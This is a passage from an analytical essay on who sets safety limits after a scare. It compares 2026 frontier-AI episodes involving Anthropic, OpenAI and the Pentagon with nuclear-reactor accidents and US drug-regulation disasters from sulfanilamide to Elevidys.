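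Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. The current text still recommends strict standards for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, notes that the company did not weaken any safeguard already in place. But GovAI was at first concerned that without the promise Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

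Version 3.4 still requires Anthropic to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it must delay until its own are at least as good. The policy requires no delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when the commercial pressure to continue would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and the November delay, which the policy did not require, supports that.

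OpenAI had already reserved the right to loosen its limits in response to a competitor's release. Its April 2025 announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

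The frameworks also had little to do with the most prominent limit of 2026, Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems, and automated research. It has no separate threshold for hacking, so Anthropic appears to have restricted Mythos Preview on its own judgement rather than because the policy required it.

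### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that they told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both nevertheless brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

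Security researchers often give the maker of a faulty product time to fix it before they publish. Here the fault lies in mathematics that many products share, so no single maker could fix it, and it was sensible to tell a government first. On 2 December, three days before the public announcement, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

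Because the methods are secret, other cryptographers cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are, and the owners of ordinary systems cannot tell whether they depend on the affected algorithms. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but Bitcoin's price still fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit. Publishing the methods would probably be worse, since attackers could use them before most organisations had changed their systems. No government order to withhold them is publicly known. The companies chose what to keep secret, and they and a few governments knew about the danger a few days before the public did.

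### When the government opposes a company's limit

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions on use, and the dispute led to the supply-chain designation (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

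Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's models. In April the White House was discussing federal agencies' use of Mythos Preview while the effort to blacklist the company continued, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). One person told Axios that agencies were seeking exceptions because they did not want to be bound by the Pentagon's "failed negotiation."

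In September, appeals judges upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, accepting the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But a federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Both rulings can stand for now because the two designations rest on different laws. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling was still in force in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

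The Pentagon has reason to worry that a supplier might alter a model the military depends on or object to a mission, and voters did not elect Anthropic to decide how the armed forces operate. But every developer that updates its own models has that kind of influence, so this concern alone does not explain why officials designated the company that had asked for conditions. If the ruling survives, other developers will know that they can lose federal business by setting a limit the government dislikes, even if no law forbids it. Anthropic learned in June that the government could also punish it for restricting a model too little.

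### The five questions

| | Mythos Preview | November measures | Cryptography findings | Pentagon dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the danger? | Anthropic | Anthropic, citing its own risks and the Hugging Face attack | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Anthropic, which objected to two uses |
| Who acted first? | Anthropic | Anthropic | The two companies | Anthropic |
| Under what authority? | The company's own choice, though officials later opposed wider access | The company's own choice | The companies' own choice, as far as is known | The company's own choice, which the Pentagon penalised |
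| How long did the limit last? | Nine weeks until a similar model with more safeguards went on general sale | Training: until January at least. Releases: no end date | Still in force | Unresolved |
| Who wrote the standing rule? | Anthropic, for its own customers | Anthropic, for itself | Nobody | Nobody, while the courts disagree |

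## Who set the limits after nuclear accidents?

Unlike frontier AI developers, American power companies have always needed the government's permission to start a reactor. The 1954 law that opened nuclear energy to private business required a federal licence to build or run a commercial reactor, so officials could stop issuing licences after an accident. But the agency that issued them in the early years also had the job of helping the industry grow.

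### One agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) developed nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Governing Legislation*. These jobs came into conflict around 1971, when small-scale tests cast doubt on the emergency cooling systems meant to keep a reactor's fuel from melting. At the time, utilities were pressing for faster licences, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to back a new type of reactor. The NRC's history of nuclear regulation recounts that the AEC tried to keep the test results from the public and withheld them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It then rushed out interim safety criteria. The news got out anyway, and the hearings that followed took 135 days.

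The AEC's regulatory staff took the tests seriously and often imposed requirements that the industry opposed. But because the AEC also promoted nuclear power, outsiders could no longer tell whether it was reassuring them as a regulator or as a promoter.

By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed, for different reasons, that one agency should promote it and another should regulate it, according to another history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One critic compared the Atomic Energy Commission, which did both, to a fox guarding a henhouse, while Nixon wanted a new agency that would license plants faster. The government historians Wellock and Boyle (2025) write that President Ford signed the split into law on 11 October 1974 and that the NRC began work the following January.

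### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its two reactors. The control room instruments were confusing, so the operators reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine, less than 20 curies escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no rise in cancer attributable to the accident.

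Government officials responded first. Governor Richard Thornburgh consulted the NRC and advised pregnant women and small children to leave the area. About 144,000 people left over five days. The NRC then stopped granting operating licences to new plants. It allowed fuel loading and low-power tests again in February 1980 and issued the next full-power licence that August. Over the next nine years it licensed more than 40 other reactors.

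President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not given safety its main attention. For example, NRC officials could label a problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and then license each plant without solving it. The commission also saw signs that the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" persisted at the NRC four years after the split, despite the new mandate from Congress.

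The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, had followed the rules on training its operators, but the commission found those rules "shallow," according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. Time also reported that the NRC proposed to fine the company $155,000, the legal maximum. Congress's auditors, the GAO, concluded in *Three Mile Island* (1980) that the NRC had known about many of the underlying deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

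Even so, the commission did not call for a moratorium on new plants. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained that the industry was relieved.

The NRC wrote the standing rules. It set stricter requirements for training, testing and licensing operators, improved emergency planning and stationed at least two inspectors at each plant. It also opened an office to study operating data from every plant, because similar malfunctions had happened elsewhere before 1979 and nobody had passed on the lesson.

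### How the industry began to police itself

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects its members. They had a strong selfish reason, since one careless company could turn the public against all of them. Rees named his study of nuclear safety after the accident, *Hostages of Each Other*, for that shared risk. He drew on more than a hundred interviews and found INPO "a powerful force for change."

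Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other utilities visits each plant, watches people work and compares their performance with INPO's standards, which often exceed federal ones. INPO then gives the plant a numerical rating.

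A bad rating from INPO can cost a company money, because the industry's mutual insurer sees the reports and the results affect what members pay. It can also embarrass chief executives. According to Claims Journal (2010), they must attend a meeting where the heads of poorly performing plants answer for their evaluations. If a company still does not act, INPO goes to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. This pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of leadership, according to presentation slides published by the think tank CSIS. Also according to the slides, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and in response a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

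INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly. That aim is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot tell which plants have the worst ratings. INPO's board is made up mostly of chief executives whose companies INPO inspects. One safeguard is that if INPO learns of a breach of federal rules, it must make sure the NRC is told.

### Peach Bottom

At Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO could do more after the government intervened than before. The most detailed record is a January 1988 letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to a committee of the company's board. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

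INPO found clear signs of decline at the plant in December 1984 and told the company's chief executive. A year later it gave the plant a 5, its lowest rating. Pate thought the company's managers were defensive, so he followed up with letters and a private meeting. The NRC also criticised the plant, and in November 1986 its chairman met the chief executive privately. That month INPO raised the rating one step, to 4.

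The situation was worse than either body had been told. In late 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to improve professionalism in the control room. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to the company's managers and, when that achieved nothing, to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Some operators had played video games, and the company's own investigation later produced allegations that nearly all of the control room operators had been asleep or inattentive at some point.

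INPO had been warning the company for more than two years, and the plant had kept running. But the company needed INPO more once the reactors were shut down. In April it asked INPO to assemble a panel of industry advisers. INPO later told board members that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that any improvements were unlikely to last because headquarters had not changed its approach.

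The NRC's commissioners were not satisfied either, and at a meeting in September they rejected the company's claim that the problems lay mainly at the plant. The rebuke from their chairman, Lando Zech, was the strongest "tongue-lashing" his spokesman had ever heard him give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO inspected the plant again that month and returned it to the lowest rating. In October the company's chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

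In his January letter, Pate bypassed the chief executive and told the directors that the company had made scapegoats of its operators, while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable for the failures. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Within three weeks, the company told the NRC that its senior management accepted full responsibility and that it was looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear work. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

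Pate was describing his own organisation's efforts, so the letter probably shows INPO at its best. Even on his account, the government's order closed the plant, not INPO's lowest rating. The order also made the company's delay expensive. INPO pushed for deeper changes in management than it expected the NRC to require. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the company needed the government's consent to reopen.

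### Did Three Mile Island stop nuclear building?

US utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident. They ordered 41 in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. This casts doubt on the common claim that the accident ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. If it did, public fear and the new rules together imposed a far stricter limit than the NRC's brief pause.

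The energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nate Hultman examined the record reactor by reactor. Koomey reports in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that about 40 per cent of reactor cancellations came before 1979. Utilities also cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. After the oil shocks, growth in electricity demand fell from about 7 per cent a year to about 3 per cent, which left utilities with more power stations than they needed. Interest rates reached about 20 per cent, making it very expensive to borrow for plants that took a decade to build. Some builders had also started work with as little as a tenth of the design complete. Costs rose in France, Germany and Britain too, where no comparable accident had occurred.

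About 60 per cent of the cancellations still came from 1979 onwards, and the accident probably contributed to some of them. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules raised costs and delayed some plants already under construction. Poberejsky, in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, goes much further and argues that the accident halted the growth of the country's reactor fleet. He estimates that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths, which illustrates that restricting a technology can also lead to deaths. But he starts from the old goal of 1,000 American plants by 2000, and the orders of 1978 make it hard to believe that utilities would have built anywhere near that many.

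The accident worsened an already weak market for new reactors. Utilities and the banks and investors that financed them had mostly stopped backing new reactors for commercial reasons, and they did not resume when the NRC started issuing licences again.

### Fukushima and the Hamaoka request

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Eight weeks later Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked a different company, Chubu Electric Power, to shut down every reactor at Hamaoka, its coastal plant near Nagoya, until it had built better defences such as a seawall. Government seismologists had estimated an 87 per cent chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 in the region within 30 years.

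Prime Minister Naoto Kan admitted that he had no legal authority to close the Hamaoka plant. "I have simply made a request," he told a reporter, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Opening Statement by Prime Minister Naoto Kan*. If the company refused, he would keep trying to persuade it. World Nuclear News' *Chubu agrees to Hamaoka shut down* noted that no Japanese politician had ever ordered the closure of a plant that met the regulator's rules. But Shanghai Daily's *Japan reactor shutdown decision delayed* called the request "a virtual order."

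Complying would be expensive. Hamaoka was Chubu's only nuclear plant, and a week before Kan's request the company had announced plans to restart one of the plant's reactors in July (*Kan asks that Hamaoka nuke plant shut down*). Toyota, Honda and Suzuki had factories in the region, and a power shortage that summer was likely. Chubu's board met on Saturday 7 May without reaching a decision, then agreed to the shutdown on Monday, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Chubu Electric agrees to shut Hamaoka nuke plant* (2011). The shutdown began that Friday.

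Chubu Electric Power's *Measures to a request for suspension of operation at Hamaoka* (2011) explained that nuclear power depended on public trust and that the request reflected growing unease. Those concerns were surely part of why Chubu agreed. But Chubu also needed officials' approval for almost everything it did with a reactor, so refusing could have hurt it later. OpenAI had reason to fear the same when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

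Kan at least made his request in public and gave a specific reason for it. But a reporter reminded him that the government had until then accepted Chubu's assurances that Hamaoka could withstand the expected earthquake. Some officials also had doubts, and one minister worried that other plants would have to close "in a domino effect," according to *Chubu Electric to halt reactors in line with Kan request*. Within a year every reactor in Japan was idle, because companies shut them down for routine inspections and could not get political consent to restart them.

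### A captured regulator, and Germany's different answer

Kan had bypassed a regulator that many Japanese no longer trusted. In July 2012 an independent commission set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's owner. It found that the regulators had come to serve the industry instead of the public. The utilities had resisted new safety rules that might interrupt their operations or weaken their position in lawsuits, and the regulators had given way. The main regulator was also part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The United States had abandoned a similar arrangement in 1974.

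After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had been part of the industry ministry. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority began work outside that ministry in September 2012. Its safety standards took effect in July 2013 and applied to existing reactors as well as new ones, so each reactor had to pass a new review before restarting. Chubu Electric had agreed to suspend its Hamaoka plant temporarily, but the plant was still shut in 2025.

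Germany set limits through binding orders and then a law. Within days of the Fukushima accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government and the German states ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down for three months. That summer parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022, and the last three stopped in April 2023. Camacho (2026) writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that Fukushima spurred this decision. But the decision restored a policy that already had wide support. An earlier government had legislated for a phase-out, and Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident.

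A German court later ruled that the first order to shut down the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because officials had not given its owner a proper hearing. Chubu had received only an informal request, so it had no order to challenge. Such a request can therefore leave a company with less legal protection than a binding order.

### How long do strict rules last?

In the United States, the stricter approach that followed Three Mile Island lasted about fifteen years before it came under serious pressure. Companies complained that the NRC's detailed standards distracted them from the most important safety problems. By the mid-1990s, Congress had taken up the complaint and told the NRC to set more objective criteria and give companies more latitude, according to the think tank Energy Innovation Reform Project (EIRP, 2026). The NRC introduced a new inspection system in 2000.

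The following year, NRC inspectors suspected corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an emergency order to shut it down. The NRC's inspector general found that senior officials held the order back, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. When workers inspected the reactor in February 2002, they found a football-sized hole in the steel of its vessel.

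The industry kept asking for lighter oversight. In a 2018 letter, its trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked for more self-assessment and fewer public disclosures of problems at plants, according to Common Dreams (2019). Demand for new reactors has since strengthened the industry's position. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up licensing, and President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC in May 2025. The Nuclear Energy Institute welcomed both in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) and asked for further changes. By September 2026, more than two dozen developers of advanced reactors were dealing with the NRC, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which also wants faster licensing.

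There is a reasonable case for some of the recent reforms. American plants run far more reliably than they did in 1979, and delay does harm when new reactors would replace coal. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find that the reforms bring real gains in efficiency, but warn that careless changes could undermine public confidence. Participants in a February 2026 discussion at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) worried, more basically, that events of the past year had challenged the NRC's independence.

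The NRC now partly relies on the industry's own policing to justify doing less itself. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." This argument is fairly good for the existing plants, whose owners all belong to INPO, but much weaker for newcomers. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. In July, TerraPower was the first advanced reactor company to become an INPO member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

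Since 1954, companies have needed a government licence to start a commercial reactor. Scares and lobbying have changed how hard a licence is to get and how closely the government watches a plant afterwards, but they have not removed the requirement.

### The five questions

| | Three Mile Island | Peach Bottom | Hamaoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the danger? | The accident revealed it, though the NRC had known of many of the weaknesses | INPO and the NRC saw the decline, and contractors reported the operators' conduct | Government seismologists |
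| Who acted first? | The state governor and the NRC | INPO warned the company, and the NRC closed the plant | The prime minister |
| Under what authority? | The NRC's power to withhold licences | A binding order | An informal request |
| How long did the limit last? | About 17 months until the next full-power licence | Two years | Still shut in 2025 |
| Who wrote the standing rule? | The NRC, with INPO adding stricter private standards | The company, under pressure from INPO and subject to the NRC's approval | Japan's new regulator |

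## Who set the limits after drug disasters?

Commercial reactors in America have always needed a federal licence, but until 1938 a company could sell a new drug without testing it or telling the government. The FDA now decides whether a drug may go on sale, a power that proposals for an FDA-style AI regulator would copy. Congress created that power after a mass poisoning in 1937 and enlarged it after the thalidomide scandal of 1962. Both times, a reform bill was already stuck in Congress when the scare began.

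### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Sulfanilamide effectively treated streptococcal infections, and patients took it safely as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, recounts that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, before sending out 633 shipments. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

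Doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association (AMA) on 11 October. The AMA's laboratory identified the poison, and the association warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard three days later, from a doctor in New York. By then Massengill had sent telegrams asking more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to return the product, without telling them it could kill. The FDA insisted on a second, blunter message.

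The agency put nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists on the search. They went through thousands of sales slips and looked for patients whose records gave only a first name. One salesman in Texas would not say where his stock had gone until state authorities jailed him. The searchers recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, and the victims had drunk the rest.

The FDA had almost no legal basis for seizing the product, because the law banned the sale of mislabelled medicines but not poisonous ones. The word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it contained none, so the FDA seized it for misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution," the agency could not have seized it. Like the officials who used export law against Anthropic in 2026, the FDA had to work with the statute available. Massengill's owner said of the deaths, "I do not feel that there was any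 responsibility on our part."

A bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had by then been stalled in Congress for five years, according to FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history. The poisonings prompted Congress to act on the bill and rewrite its sections on drugs. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, eight months after the first warnings. The Act required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. It also let the agency inspect factories and ask courts for injunctions.

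However, if the FDA did not object to an application within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already widely used in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be an easy case.

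Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, all found gaps in the application. In an oral history published by the FDA, Kelsey recalled that many of the doctors' reports were "more testimonials than scientific studies." She told Merrell within the 60 days that the application was incomplete, which prevented automatic approval. The company sent more material, but she was still not satisfied. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the British Medical Journal linking long use of thalidomide to painful nerve damage. She thought a drug that could injure an adult in a few months might also harm a fetus exposed to it for longer. She asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, but Merrell had very little.

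The company wanted its drug on sale by Christmas, the best season for sedatives, and it kept telephoning Kelsey. It also complained to her superior and threatened to go to the commissioner, according to agency historian John Swann in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Her superiors supported her. Kelsey took it for granted that a reviewer "was going to get bullied and pressured by industry."

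In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the German manufacturer withdrew it. Swann puts the worldwide toll at 8,000 to 10,000 children, plus an unknown number of stillbirths.

Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market, but Americans still took it because the 1938 Act controlled sales and left companies largely free to give out unapproved drugs for research. Merrell had quietly sent doctors millions of tablets, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). It had told some of them that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. Between 15,000 and 20,000 patients received the drug, including more than 600 pregnant women. Swann counts about 17 affected newborns in the United States, around ten of them exposed through this supposed research and the others through tablets their parents had brought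 from abroad.

The FDA knew of only a few dozen of the doctors who had the tablets, because Merrell's application had named no others. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that Merrell wrote to just 37 of the more than 1,200 doctors after the German withdrawal. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. In April Helen Taussig, a heart specialist, told Kelsey about the affected children she had examined in Germany, and the FDA then demanded a full list of the doctors. Merrell reported that its recall was complete on 20 July, nearly eight months after the drug had come off the German market. Kelsey's refusal kept the drug off the market because the law required her consent before any sale, but nobody at the FDA had comparable power over the research tablets.

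### The 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly because of its prices, and introduced a reform bill in 1961. The industry, the AMA and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first. Kefauver's staff leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post, which put it on the front page on 15 July 1962. President Kennedy signed the bill that October.

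The best-known change required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The requirement came out of Kefauver's hearings, where a former drug company executive had said that some advertised products didn't work. Thalidomide had not exposed a need for it, since the drug worked as a sedative and Kelsey had blocked it under the existing safety rule.

Other changes did address what Merrell had done. Under the amendments and the regulations that followed in 1963, a company had to send the FDA its safety evidence before testing a drug on people, name the doctors involved and report alarming side effects immediately. A late addition by Senator Jacob Javits required patients' consent before they were given an experimental drug. The law also ended automatic approval of new drugs.

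The final law mostly did not address Kefauver's original complaint about prices, and it left drug patents alone. The thalidomide scandal gave the bill enough support to pass, but much of its content reflected what his committee had been working on before Americans had heard of the drug.

### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, in 1999, after the FDA approved it under the stricter rules. A trial called VIGOR, reported in 2000, compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The Vioxx patients, who took a high dose, had about five times as many heart attacks, according to an FDA drug safety official's statement to the Senate, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*. But the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck's researchers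 chose the naproxen explanation, according to NEJM Clinician.

The FDA and Merck negotiated from February 2001 until April 2002 before agreeing on a new label, and each rejected several of the other's proposals. Sandra Kweder of the FDA later told senators that the agency had no power to dictate a label once a drug was on sale, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels*. The new label gave the heart attack figures from VIGOR. It also cited a trial in Alzheimer's patients that had found no increase in risk over placebo after 14 months, according to Kweder's written testimony.

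A third trial, APPROVe, settled the question. Merck was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, and about half of the roughly 2,600 patients took a placebo. Patients who took Vioxx for longer than 18 months had more heart attacks and strokes than those on placebo. In the results published in 2005, 46 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 on placebo. Naproxen could not explain the difference, because the comparison group took a placebo instead.

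Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, without an order from the FDA. Its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, believed the company could have kept selling the drug with a new label. Vioxx had annual sales of $2.5 billion, and Merck's shares fell 27 per cent that day, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. Gilmartin may have been right about the label, since an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 the following February that Vioxx could return to the market, but Merck never brought it back.

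So Merck imposed a stricter limit than the regulator had asked for, as Johnson & Johnson did with Tylenol. But it did so four years after VIGOR, when more than 80 million patients had taken the drug. *Failing the Public Health* (2004), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, blamed both the company and the FDA for missing the earlier warnings. Merck also had less of a choice than Gilmartin's statement suggests, since a label warning that Vioxx nearly doubled the risk of heart attack would have driven away many patients and invited lawsuits.

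Nobody knows how many people Vioxx harmed. Graham estimated that as many as 139,000 Americans suffered serious side effects and that 26,000 to 55,600 died, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). His superior at the FDA disputed the figures at the same hearing. Graham applied the extra risk seen in trials to everyone taking the drug, so his estimate depends on how closely those users resembled the trial patients and how long they took it. But even if he overestimated the deaths tenfold, Vioxx killed far more Americans than Elixir Sulfanilamide.

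Vioxx caused a slower scare because its harm was hard to see. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed its victims within weeks through a distinctive kidney failure, but doctors seldom suspect a painkiller when an older person with arthritis has a heart attack. It took large controlled trials to reveal the pattern, and Merck was running the most important ones.

Congress responded in 2007, three years after the withdrawal, with a law that also renewed the fees companies pay the FDA to review their drugs. The House passed it by 405 votes to 7 and the Senate unanimously, according to Arnold & Porter's *The FDA Amendments Act of 2007* (2007). The law let the FDA require label changes and impose binding plans for managing a drug's risks. It also let the FDA require companies to study a drug after approval, which had been voluntary, as Ropes & Gray's *Congress Passes Food and Drug Administration Amendments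 of 2007* (2007) explains. These powers would have shortened the argument over the Vioxx label, but they did not include a quick way to order an ordinary medicine off the market.

### Elevidys

The FDA faced that gap in July 2025 with Elevidys, Sarepta Therapeutics' gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The FDA approved the therapy in 2023, although some of the agency's scientists doubted that it worked, and widened the approval a year later. By June 2025, two teenage boys who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment. Sarepta stopped supplying the drug for patients who could not walk but kept shipping it for those who could.

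Then a third death became public, that of a 51-year-old man in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy, which used the same type of virus to carry a gene into the body. On Friday 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, and announced that the company had refused. Sarepta said its data showed no new danger to patients who could walk, and told families in its *Duchenne Community Letter 7.18.2025* (2025) that it would keep shipping the drug for those patients.

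The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval, but the procedure can take months or years, so the agency normally asks the company informally to stop shipping the drug, and companies almost always agree, according to WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025).

Sarepta gave way on Monday. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, said that "maintaining that productive working relationship required this temporary suspension," as quoted in BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*. He did not say that the company had changed its mind about the drug's safety. The FDA had already shown how a bad relationship could hurt the company. On the day of its request, the agency halted Sarepta's trials for another form of muscular dystrophy, using a binding power that dates from the 1962 reforms, and revoked a special status for the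 company's gene-delivery technology. Sarepta also sold three other Duchenne drugs whose benefits it had yet to confirm. Meanwhile, a major children's hospital in Los Angeles had paused treatment on its own, so the company was going to lose some sales anyway.

On 28 July, within a week of the restriction taking effect, the FDA said Sarepta could resume shipping Elevidys for patients who could walk. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* described the reversal as puzzling, because the FDA had cleared Elevidys of causing the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil but had said nothing new about the three deaths behind its request. Families of patients had objected strongly to the suspension, and the FDA said it would keep listening to them. Since no patient who could walk was known to have died of liver failure from the drug, the agency may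 well have asked for too much at first.

The FDA (2025) set lasting limits on Elevidys in November. It ended its approval for patients who cannot walk, added its most prominent type of warning and required Sarepta to follow 200 patients for at least a year. It relied on the powers Congress had added after Vioxx. The new label came about four months after the July request, while negotiations over Vioxx took 14 months, but the deaths from Elevidys were also much easier to connect to the drug.

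Doctors and families could set stricter limits of their own. Sales of Elevidys were still declining a year later, when Sarepta appointed a new chief executive (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

### What does approval before sale cost?

Patients can die waiting for a good drug as well as from taking a bad one, but those who die waiting are harder to identify, and their deaths rarely cause a scare. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this harm in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the years before the 1962 amendments to model how many new drugs companies would introduce as the market grew. The model predicted about 40 a year after the amendments, roughly the earlier average, but companies introduced about 16.

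Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law. He found little sign that it had kept out many useless drugs, partly because sales of drugs introduced before 1962 had held up as doctors gained experience with them. He concluded that the amendments hurt consumers about as much as a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all their prescription drugs.

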